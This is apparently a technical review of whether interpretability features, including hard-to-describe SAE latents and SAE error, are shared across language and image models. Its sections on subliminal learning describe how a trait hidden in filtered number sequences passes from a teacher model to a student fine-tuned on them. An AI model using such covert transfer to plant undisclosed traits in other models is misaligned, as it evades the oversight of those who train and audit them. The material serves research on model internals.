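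For the base and chat models, then, the penalty produced much of the apparent link between being hard to describe and being specific to one model. But a fine-tuned model differs from its base much less than separately trained models differ from each other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied crosscoders to separately trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model to counter the bias towards shared latents. In artificial data, this found more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false positives. In the real models, it found a Qwen latent that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions, but most latents in the reserved parts showed no meaningful difference in behaviour.

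Jiralerspong and Bricken's check for exclusivity can't be extended as it stands to latents that are hard to describe. They used a separately trained linear map to transfer a latent's direction into the other model, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. They tested only latents with a good label and a clear steering effect. They also point out that when a latent is exclusive, the other model has no matching direction but may still represent the concept.

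### Are shared latents the important ones?

The unlabelled remainder may matter less if the features that models share are also the ones that do most of the work. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on three image models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard image classifier. At each step, one model encoded a batch of images and all three decoders had to reconstruct their own model's activations from the result. They measured a latent's importance by its energy:

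energy = ‖average value × direction‖²

A latent's energy had a correlation of 0.63 with how often it fired in all three models at once, and 0.89 among latents that did so at least 1,000 times. But both quantities increase with how often the latent fires overall. If a latent fires on twice as many image patches at the same strength, its average value doubles, its energy quadruples, and it has twice as many chances to fire together with the other models. The proportion of firings that coincide is a fairer measure. It was 50% to 80% for roughly the 100 latents with the highest energy and declined gradually for latents with less energy.

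The language models show a similar pattern. *SharedSAE* selected the top 128 latents separately for each of four models, and at a typical position, 59 of them were the same in all four. Those 59 explained about 73% of the variance, and adding each model's other 69 raised this to only 80%. The overlap is therefore greatest among the latents that contribute most. The cutoff at 128 may exaggerate this pattern, because a latent that ranks 125th in one model and 130th in another counts as a disagreement even if its values are nearly the same.

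Some of the latents that the image models did not share were easy to describe. Thasarathan and colleagues found several that fired only for DinoV2, including ones for converging perspective lines and for tilted scenes. They also found that only 23% to 38% of the joint dictionary's latents had a match in separately trained SAEs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training favours features that all the models represent well. Some of the mismatch probably reflects ordinary SAE instability. Comparing the joint dictionary with a second one could measure that instability.

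### The variance outside the dictionary

Even the separate SAEs for the four language models left about 17% of the variance unexplained, and Ognev and colleagues did not test whether that part corresponds between models. They also fit linear maps from each model's activations to every other's. These maps predicted 61% of the variance on average, but they would have to predict more than 90% to guarantee some shared linear error.

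Reserving latents for each model did not reduce the unexplained variance either. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance with or without them. If the error consisted largely of features crowded out by the shared ones, one might expect reserved latents to reduce it, though 5% of the dictionary may be too little to do so. Neither dictionary covers unusually large activations, because Jiralerspong and Bricken's training ignored those with more than twice the median norm, and Ognev and colleagues used layers without massive activations.

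Minder and colleagues compared two models' errors more directly by swapping them. They ran the later layers of Gemma's chat model on the base model's activations and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Replacing the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, while keeping the base error, closed 59% of this gap over full responses. Replacing only the error closed slightly more. Over the first few tokens of a response, replacing the reconstruction closed much more of the gap than replacing the error.

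So the errors of these two models differ in ways that affect their output, although one was fine-tuned from the other. They also have something in common, since complete shrinkage leaves features in the base model's error even though the chat model's latents capture them. The same swap between separately trained models would require a way to map one model's errors to the other's, but a joint dictionary only connects the parts of the activations that its latents represent.

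## Can signals that people cannot describe carry over from one model to another?

Signals that people cannot describe can carry over from one model to another, but some do so reliably only when the second model is a copy of the first. The evidence comes from two lines of research that began without SAEs, one on image classifiers and one on language models. In both, researchers train a new model on data in which people can see nothing relevant, then test what it has learned. Successful transfer shows that the two models share something people can't read, but not that any particular latent has a counterpart, or how much of a model's unlabelled content behaves the same way.

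### Image patterns too faint to see

An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that still make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers had mostly treated such errors as flaws in the models. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes alter real features of the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

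average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the most harmful small change δ to each image:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A feature is non-robust if it normally helps predict the correct class but stops doing so under the worst invisible change to the input. Suppose y · f averages 0.3 for a faint texture, and an invisible change can lower it by 0.5. The worst-case average is then −0.2, so the texture points to the wrong class. A shape that averages 0.8 and can be lowered by 0.1 still averages 0.7 in the worst case, so it stays useful.

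The definition doesn't mention human understanding. Non-robust features are therefore only analogous to latents that are hard to describe. Non-robust features look like noise to people because they depend on tiny differences between pixels, whereas a hard-to-describe latent may fire on words that people can easily see.

To test whether non-robust features are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to another class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the result is a set of ordinary pictures with wrong labels. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images:

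| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most convincing because the new classifiers scored well above chance even though the visible features would lead to the wrong answer. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns the visible features of dogs will call normal dogs cats.

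Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on images of the last kind, which they had altered using a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This is what one would expect if architectures share non-robust features to different degrees, though five is a small sample. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) adds that the new classifiers can't simply have copied the first one's weights, because the experiment works across architectures.

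### Replies and later tests

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises six comments published in the journal Distill. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reproduced the main experiment. Goh found that the alterations also carry a little of the robust features with random labels, but found no sign of this with fixed labels. Eric Wallace showed that a model can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as another model's mistakes. Some of those signals are easy to describe. If a classifier labels a horse on grass as a frog, a model trained on that mistake learns to associate green backgrounds with frogs. So a label that looks wrong doesn't prove that people can't describe the signal behind it.

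Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that fool one model but do not transfer to others, and classifiers trained on them did badly on normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both results on CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. Those trained on the non-transferring kind reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

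Crawford and colleagues then trained four more copies of the classifier from other seeds and measured how much each successful alteration changed the copies' average answer. When no pixel value could change by more than 3 on a scale of 255, about 40% of the alterations hardly affected the other copies. With a limit of 8, that share was only 0.2%. So some of a single classifier's unreadable weaknesses come from the data and recur across seeds, while others are specific to its weights.

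*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) found that the experiment also worked on five sets of medical images. On one, the new classifier reached 59%, compared with 11% for chance. This version used random labels and a single architecture, so Goh's concern applies and the results provide little evidence about transfer between different models.

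The main challenge is that non-robust features may be useful only for one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted these features from ordinary classifiers and used them to train models that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy achieved with the original images under all four training methods, while non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst. All the features tested came from classifiers, so models trained without labels may still have non-robust features of their own. But the result suggests that two models need a similar task, as well as similar data, to share such features.

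### Readable features, unreadable interference

Superposition, in which features share dimensions, may explain why these signals look like noise and why they transfer. Many small changes to unrelated features can add up to a large change in one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that more superposition made toy models easier to fool, and that training them to resist adversarial examples reduced superposition. In real image classifiers, SAEs with the same number of active latents had lower reconstruction error when the classifier was more resistant to adversarial examples.

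This is the closest link between non-robust features and SAE error, but it is indirect because Gorton and Lewis used SAE error as a stand-in for superposition, which nobody can measure directly in a real network. They also did not test whether one network's error matches another's.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied transfer in small networks that squeeze evidence for several classes through a few dimensions. The most effective small change for turning class j into class k alters the input for each class i in proportion to

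vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores evidence for class i, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which it reads classes j and k. Rotating all these directions together leaves the product unchanged. Two networks with the same arrangement of features therefore have the same weaknesses, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other.

Whether separately trained networks arranged their features the same way depended on the data. When the inputs varied independently, each seed arranged its features differently, and only 5% of adversarial examples transferred. That share rose to 33% when correlations linked the inputs in pairs, and to 98% when they linked all the classes in a ring. In larger image classifiers, the pattern of overlap between classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds. The features in these experiments are the classes themselves, which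 all have names, so a signal can look like noise to people even if it consists entirely of describable features that interfere with one another.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

In 2025, Cloud and others reported a signal that depends much more on the particular model, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model in a prompt that it loves owls, then have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to owls and fine-tune a "student" on the numbers, and the student also comes to prefer owls. The effect also occurs with code and written-out reasoning. It occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

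*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) fine-tuned two student models on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model prompted to love cats. The student that started from the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap.

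Cloud and others gave a theoretical reason why the starting weights matter. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, develop it for networks with extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. If J holds the rates at which an output changes with each weight, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JᵀΔ. One training step to close this gap moves the student by ηJJᵀΔ, where η is the step size. The student's movement in the teacher's direction is then proportional to

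Δ · (ηJJᵀΔ) = η‖JᵀΔ‖²

which can't be negative. For example, take two weights and an output that is their sum. If Δ is (2, −1), the teacher's output rises by 1, so the student raises both weights equally. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the step as a whole still points partly towards the teacher, because 2 − 1 is positive. Matching an irrelevant output can therefore pass on whatever else the teacher learned. If the student starts from other weights, the gap also reflects the different starts and the student's J is different too, so the guarantee disappears.

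Li and colleagues tested this by training one network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a second network, the student, only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student recognised digits well above chance, but only when the two networks had the same starting weights.

For language models, Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a single direction in the activations. The prompt shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, and fine-tuning on the numbers shifts the student's along nearly the same one. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. Students also learned random directions, which have no describable meaning, but no recognisable trait appeared in those cases.

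Blank and colleagues argue that a direction for "cats" has some effects common to all models, such as more talk of cats, and others specific to one model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. To test this, they shifted an OLMo model along its own direction for a trait, and it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model had written under the same trait. So two models can share a describable feature but differ in its side effects.

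### Exceptions across model families

The restriction to a shared starting model is not absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common and measured how much the numbers raised the student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. They counted the runs in which the student ended up above every control student:

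| Models | What differs | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Nothing | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia-160M | Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia-160M | Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M | Both | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo-1B | Nothing | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo-1B | Training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo-1B | Starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo-1B | Both | 37% | 2.5 |
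| Pythia-160M and 410M | Size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | Architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is real even between different architectures, where 774 runs beat every control and chance would rarely produce more than 229 such runs. But the medians exclude unsuccessful runs, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

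Changing only the order of the training data cut the median gain in Pythia from 35.3 points to 6.0. The signal therefore depends on the particular network that training produced, not only on its starting weights. In OLMo, students that shared only the training text with their teacher did at least as well as those that shared only the starting weights, so some of the signal may come from the data.

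Tang and colleagues also found that the published Pythia copies that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights had all started from the same weights. They had to retrain two models for their comparison. Anyone using those copies to test convergence would overestimate it.

In a second setting, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the animals' names. When Tang and colleagues removed the names and had the student learn only from the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, while some of the preference still passed between identical models. In this comparison, mostly the readable part of the signal passed between different models.

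Failed transfer is also weaker evidence than successful transfer, because a student may fail to respond to a signal that another model would pick up. Some Pythia checkpoints, saved at different points in training, were good teachers but poor students.

### Which kind of signal do latents and SAE error resemble?

Nobody has sorted latents or SAE error in this way, so we can only infer the answer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests a criterion. If training on similar data doesn't by itself produce the structure that links a trait to the numbers, two networks must start out very similar to end up with the same structure. The test for an unlabelled latent is then whether training on the text is enough for every model to learn it.

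Many hard-to-describe latents probably resemble non-robust features in that they are useful whatever the model's starting weights were. For example, a latent for some subtle regularity of spelling or formatting helps predict the next token in any case. Language models also share the task of next-token prediction, so the poor transfer between image models trained with different methods is less of a concern. The joint dictionary for four language models fits this view, since most of its latents correlated well but few had clear labels.

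The way a model packs its features together may be more like the subliminal signal. If a latent combines two features only because they happen to lie close together in one model, there is no reason to expect the same latent in another. Correlations in text should make much of the packing similar across models. But rare features that hardly ever occur together barely constrain the arrangement, and a limited dictionary is especially likely to miss rare features. Some latents disappear when only the SAE is retrained, so they fit neither description.

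SAE error is probably a mixture of features missing from the dictionary and other kinds of error. The missing features should be about as universal across models as other features of similar rarity. The linear error seems to contain more of them than the nonlinear error does, so it is more likely to converge.

Restoring the error improves a model's own predictions, but this doesn't establish that the error reflects something in the text that other models would learn too. The model's later layers may rely on patterns in the error that no other model shares. In subliminal learning, a slight preference for certain numbers can similarly have a large effect on a copy of the teacher and almost none on a different model.

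## Does leaving out illegible features change the verdict?

Leaving out illegible features can raise or lower a measure of convergence, depending on how well the omitted features match across models. For example, Lan and colleagues report high similarity scores between language models, but those scores cover only a minority of the latents.

### What do the filters remove?

Lan and colleagues paired each latent with its most correlated latent in the other model. They then looked at the five tokens on which each latent fired most strongly and dropped a pair if these included a space, a newline, a padding token or one of several punctuation marks. They called such latents "non-concept features". They also dropped pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, pairs in which several latents were matched to the same one, and, by default, pairs with a correlation below 0.1. These filters typically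 left about 20% of pairs, with a range of 10% to 30%, but only 7% for a late layer of two Llama models.

The counts in their appendix separate two of these steps:

| Layers compared | Left after the non-concept filter | Left after also dropping shared partners |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m layer 3, Pythia-160m layer 1 | 81% | 18% |
| Pythia-70m layer 3, Pythia-160m layer 5 | 25% | 15% |
| Gemma-1-2B layer 12, Gemma-2-2B layer 14 | 26% | 22% |

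The final shares are similar, but the loss comes mostly from shared partners in the first row and mostly from the tokens in the other two.

The token filter is only a rough test of legibility, because it can drop latents that are easy to describe, such as one that fires on every comma. Wang and colleagues found punctuation detectors among the best-matched latents in Pythia and Mamba, so dropping them should lower the measured agreement.

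The filter also catches latents that have nothing to do with punctuation. Suppose one token in eight is on the list. If a latent's five strongest tokens were a random sample of the text, the filter would drop it with a probability of

1 − (7/8)⁵ = 0.49

Some dense latents may come close to this case, so the filter could remove many of them, including kinds whose functions recur across models. The filter probably also removes many unreliable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that rarely reappear in a retrained SAE are more likely than stable ones to respond to punctuation, capital letters or word fragments.

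Some illegible latents will pass the filter. Latent 2 from the earlier example fires on "Tuesday", "February" and the B of "Plan B". If its partner in Model B fires on "Tuesday" and "Thursday", both lists of top tokens will probably include "Tuesday", so the pair will stay.

### How much does the filter raise the score?

Lan and colleagues measured the effect most directly on two SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, that they trained from different seeds on one small model, TinyStories-1L-21M. In this test, the token filter covered only full stops and padding, and it raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. When they instead filtered on seven randomly chosen tokens, in ten separate runs, the score stayed at 0.73. When they searched for partners in the other direction, the full-stop and padding filter raised the score from 0.80 to 0.94 and left 13,073 pairs.

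The control suggests that the dropped pairs were worse than average. It would be more convincing if the seven tokens had been as common as a full stop, because filtering on rare tokens removes few latents.

A modest number of bad pairs could explain the whole difference. If a share q of the pairs is no better than random and the rest are as good as the filtered ones, SVCCA should fall to roughly

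(1 − q) × 0.94

With q at 22%, this gives 0.73. But a pair can be bad either because the second SAE has no counterpart for the latent, or because it has one and matching by correlation paired the latent with something else.

Lan and colleagues favour the second explanation. A model can gather information about a sentence at its punctuation marks. One latent might fire on the exclamation mark after a person's name because it tracks names, and another on the exclamation mark after "ate" because it tracks food. The two could be paired even though each has a better counterpart elsewhere. They also suggest that their text samples, of 22,500 to 30,000 tokens in the main comparisons, may have been too small to tell such latents apart. Tripling the sample for Pythia barely changed the scores, but the filters were apparently still in place, so this doesn't show whether more text would have helped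 match the dropped latents correctly.

Another result from the same experiment supports their explanation. When Lan and colleagues paired the two SAEs' latents by direction instead of by firing, each latent had a different partner, and the average cosine similarity was 0.9. Among 16,384 random directions in the model's 1,024 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. SVCCA with these pairs was 0.92, but this adds little evidence because they had chosen the pairs by direction.

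So most of the dropped latents probably had counterparts, but the average could hide a poorly matched group. If a fifth of the latents had a cosine of 0.5 and the rest had 1, the average would still be 0.9. There is no separate figure for the punctuation latents. The experiment also changed only the SAE seed, not the model.

### What the filtered scores do show

Lan and colleagues hypothesize that models share some highly similar subspaces, not that whole dictionaries correspond. They write that many other parts of the dictionaries are dissimilar, but that this could be due to the limits of SAEs. A poor match therefore does not establish that the models lack a common feature.

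The evidence for that narrower claim is strong. The middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B score 0.70, while shuffled pairs score 0.009. The filters alone can't explain this gap, because the shuffled pairs come from the same filtered set. But the gap doesn't indicate how many latents would pass a fair test.

Even for the remaining features, representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives a much lower score than SVCCA. RSA takes the distance between every two latents in one model and checks whether their counterparts in the other are similarly far apart. For the same two Gemma layers, it gave 0.195, still well above the chance level of 0.0004 from shuffled pairs.

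The scores can also depend heavily on which pairs are included. SVCCA between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m was 0.03 with shared partners included and 0.35 without them.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose Model A has 1,000 latents, 300 of them are legible, and 70% of the legible ones have a match in Model B. A study restricted to legible latents will report a match rate of 70%. The true rate depends on the other 700:

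| Match rate of the other 700 | Matches among all 1,000 | True match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 210 | 21% |
| 20% | 350 | 35% |
| 80% | 770 | 77% |
| 100% | 910 | 91% |

In general, if s is the share of latents that are legible,

reported rate − true rate = (1 − s) × (match rate of legible latents − match rate of the rest)

A study that leaves out illegible latents overstates convergence if they match less often than legible ones, and understates it if they match more often. The possible error grows with the share of latents left out, 1 − s. If a study keeps only 20% of its latents and all of them match, the true match rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

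Existing estimates of how many unlabelled features match across models differ widely. Most of the Pythia latents that GPT-4o could not interpret had very low correlations with anything in Mamba, which suggests a match rate near the bottom of the table. This estimate is probably too low, because training SAEs separately adds mismatches. In the joint dictionary of *SharedSAE*, probably at least 80% of the latents below the clarity threshold of 0.9 correlated above 0.5 between models. That estimate is probably too high, because joint training rewards agreement. It is therefore uncertain even whether leaving these features out makes convergence look stronger or weaker than it is.

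### Why a shared keyword is worse than a label

A filter on labels can use information from one model alone. Whether a latent in Model A has a good label doesn't depend on Model B, so the match rate among labelled latents is a fair estimate for those latents, even if it is a poor one for the rest. But requiring a pair to share a top keyword selects pairs for the agreement that the study is meant to measure.

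Suppose each of 1,000 latents is paired with its best candidate, and only 200 of these pairs are true counterparts. If 90% of true pairs and 5% of false ones share a top keyword, the filter keeps 180 true pairs and 40 false ones, so 82% of the pairs it keeps are correct. If 600 pairs were true counterparts instead, it would keep 540 true pairs and 20 false ones, and 96% would be correct. Convergence triples between the two cases, but the percentage correct rises by only 14 points. The number of pairs kept is more informative, because it rises from 220 to 560.

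By this logic, the share of pairs that Lan and colleagues kept is itself evidence about convergence. They kept about 50% between Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, and usually near 20% between separately trained models. But the share also depends on the quality of the SAEs. With SAEs trained on only 100 million tokens, they kept 2% to 4% of pairs, compared with 20% to 30% for EleutherAI's SAEs, which were trained on about 8 billion. The share therefore doesn't directly measure the rate of convergence.

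The keyword rule also favours latents for single words. For example, two models might each have a latent that tracks emotion, but its strongest examples might all be on "joy" in one model and on "grief" in the other. The rule would drop this pair, although the latents may represent the same thing.

### Does a good label mean the model learned the feature?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a latent with a good label does not necessarily reflect what a model has learned, which makes dropping illegible latents harder to justify. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

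Labels for the random models often scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, particularly in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the input to a trained model with fresh random noise at every token, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. Scores fell close to chance. Good labels therefore seem to require a consistent input for each word, but not a trained model.

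Most latents in the random models were simple. One in the middle of an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "trainers", and another in an earlier layer fires on "papers". Heap and colleagues measured this by calculating the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which is low if a latent fires on one word and high if it fires on many. Average entropy rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay lower in random models. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many tokens and still had good labels, so passing a filter that required both would be better evidence of learning than passing a cutoff on label scores alone. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones without the difference appearing in average label scores.

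This is a particular problem for the keyword rule, since two latents that both fire on "trainers" will share a top keyword whether or not either model has learned anything. Lan and colleagues tested for it by comparing SAEs on a trained Pythia-70m with SAEs on a copy in which they had randomised all the weights except the embeddings (the input vectors for each token). SVCCA scores were very low, so the text alone does not explain the high scores between trained models. But about 1% of pairs still passed the filters, against 2% to 4% in other comparisons that used SAEs with the same small training budget. A sizeable share of the pairs that passed in those comparisons could therefore be simple word detectors that need no learning.

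A latent can be legible even if the SAE did not learn its direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping each latent's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. Labels for these latents predicted their firing with an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

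Reappearance across SAE seeds is a better test than legibility because it clearly separated the trained GPT-2 from the random one in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments. A study that has to leave out some latents can therefore better justify dropping those that fail to reappear across seeds on Model A. This rule doesn't use Model B, so it avoids selecting on agreement. However, it also discards latents from subspaces that recur even though their individual latents do not.

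### Searches that start from a known concept

Some studies start with a concept and look for it in each model. Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 list words for categories such as emotions and countries, pruned the lists by hand, and collected latents whose top tokens included those words. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 24 pairs of emotion latents had an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled. The result was less clear for country latents in two Gemma models, where 21 pairs had an SVCCA of 0.39, against 0.17 when shuffled (p = 0.07).

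The groups also scored higher than random sets of latents of the same size, but this may be because their pairs were well correlated, not because the latents were related in meaning. Lan and colleagues propose, but did not run, a test using equally well-correlated pairs on mixed topics. The latents they found may also be narrower than the categories suggest. In Pythia-70m, the most common words in the emotion group were "free" and "pain", with four latents each.

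*SharedSAE* describes a stricter search for 13 families of concepts that earlier interpretability work had reported. For each family, Ognev and colleagues wrote eight matched pairs of texts and kept a latent only if it responded in the right direction in all four models. A latent that responded in a random direction in each model would pass this test one time in 16, so chance alone could let through as many as 2,048 of the 32,768 latents. Ognev and colleagues therefore also checked that each candidate's strongest activations on new text fitted the concept. Most candidates failed because they tracked a related topic instead. The six latents presented as survivors include latents for both ends of a scale from good to bad, and one of the six responds to the same concept in two languages.

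Korznikov and colleagues show that a large dictionary makes such searches easier than they look. They picked the single latent that best identified a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the programming language of some code. At one sparsity setting, an SAE with fixed random directions reached 0.70 accuracy, the same as a fully trained one, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept. Finding a latent for sentiment in two models is therefore good evidence that both contain information about sentiment, but weaker evidence that both represent it as a single feature.

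Concept-first searches, which start from a list of concepts, can establish that models share a particular feature, but they can't estimate what proportion of features is shared because nobody knows how many concepts the list omits. It necessarily omits features that people can't describe.

### How to report a match rate

A study can avoid most of these problems by reporting the latents it would otherwise leave out. For the 1,000 latents above, with a 20% match rate among the illegible ones and invented figures for variance, the result might look like this:

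| Part of the activation | Latents | Match rate | Share of variance | Share of variance in matched latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with good labels | 300 | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Latents with poor labels | 700 | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| SAE error | – | – | 20% | Not tested |
| Total | 1,000 | 35% | 100% | 65%, plus any shared error |

A study of legible latents alone would report only the 70% in the first row.

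A study should first report the match rate for all active latents, in both directions and before applying any filter. If a later analysis uses filters, the study should report how many latents each one removed, in the order applied. It should also report results at several cutoffs for what counts as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues used several cutoffs to compare SAEs trained with different seeds, and found that the share of stable latents fell as the cutoff rose but the ranking of SAE designs hardly changed.

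The breakdown by label score is more useful with several bands than with a single cutoff. The labels should come from one model, and the scores from text not used for matching. Each band also needs its own null baseline and comparison across SAE seeds, to show how much of the mismatch could come from the SAEs.

Weighting by variance prevents a large number of rarely used latents from dominating the result. *SharedSAE* does something similar by reporting both the share of latents and the share of selections. The 86% of latents with correlations above 0.5 account for 96% of all the times a model selected a latent, while the 3.4% with correlations near zero account for 0.1%. To weight by variance instead, one can remove a group of latents and record how much the explained variance falls, although the results for different groups won't add up exactly because latents overlap.

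Variance explained can't replace the count of latents, however. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Two models' matched latents could also explain most of the variance even if most of the models' rare features were never compared. Some of those features would be in the SAE error, so the error needs its own row even when nobody has tested it.
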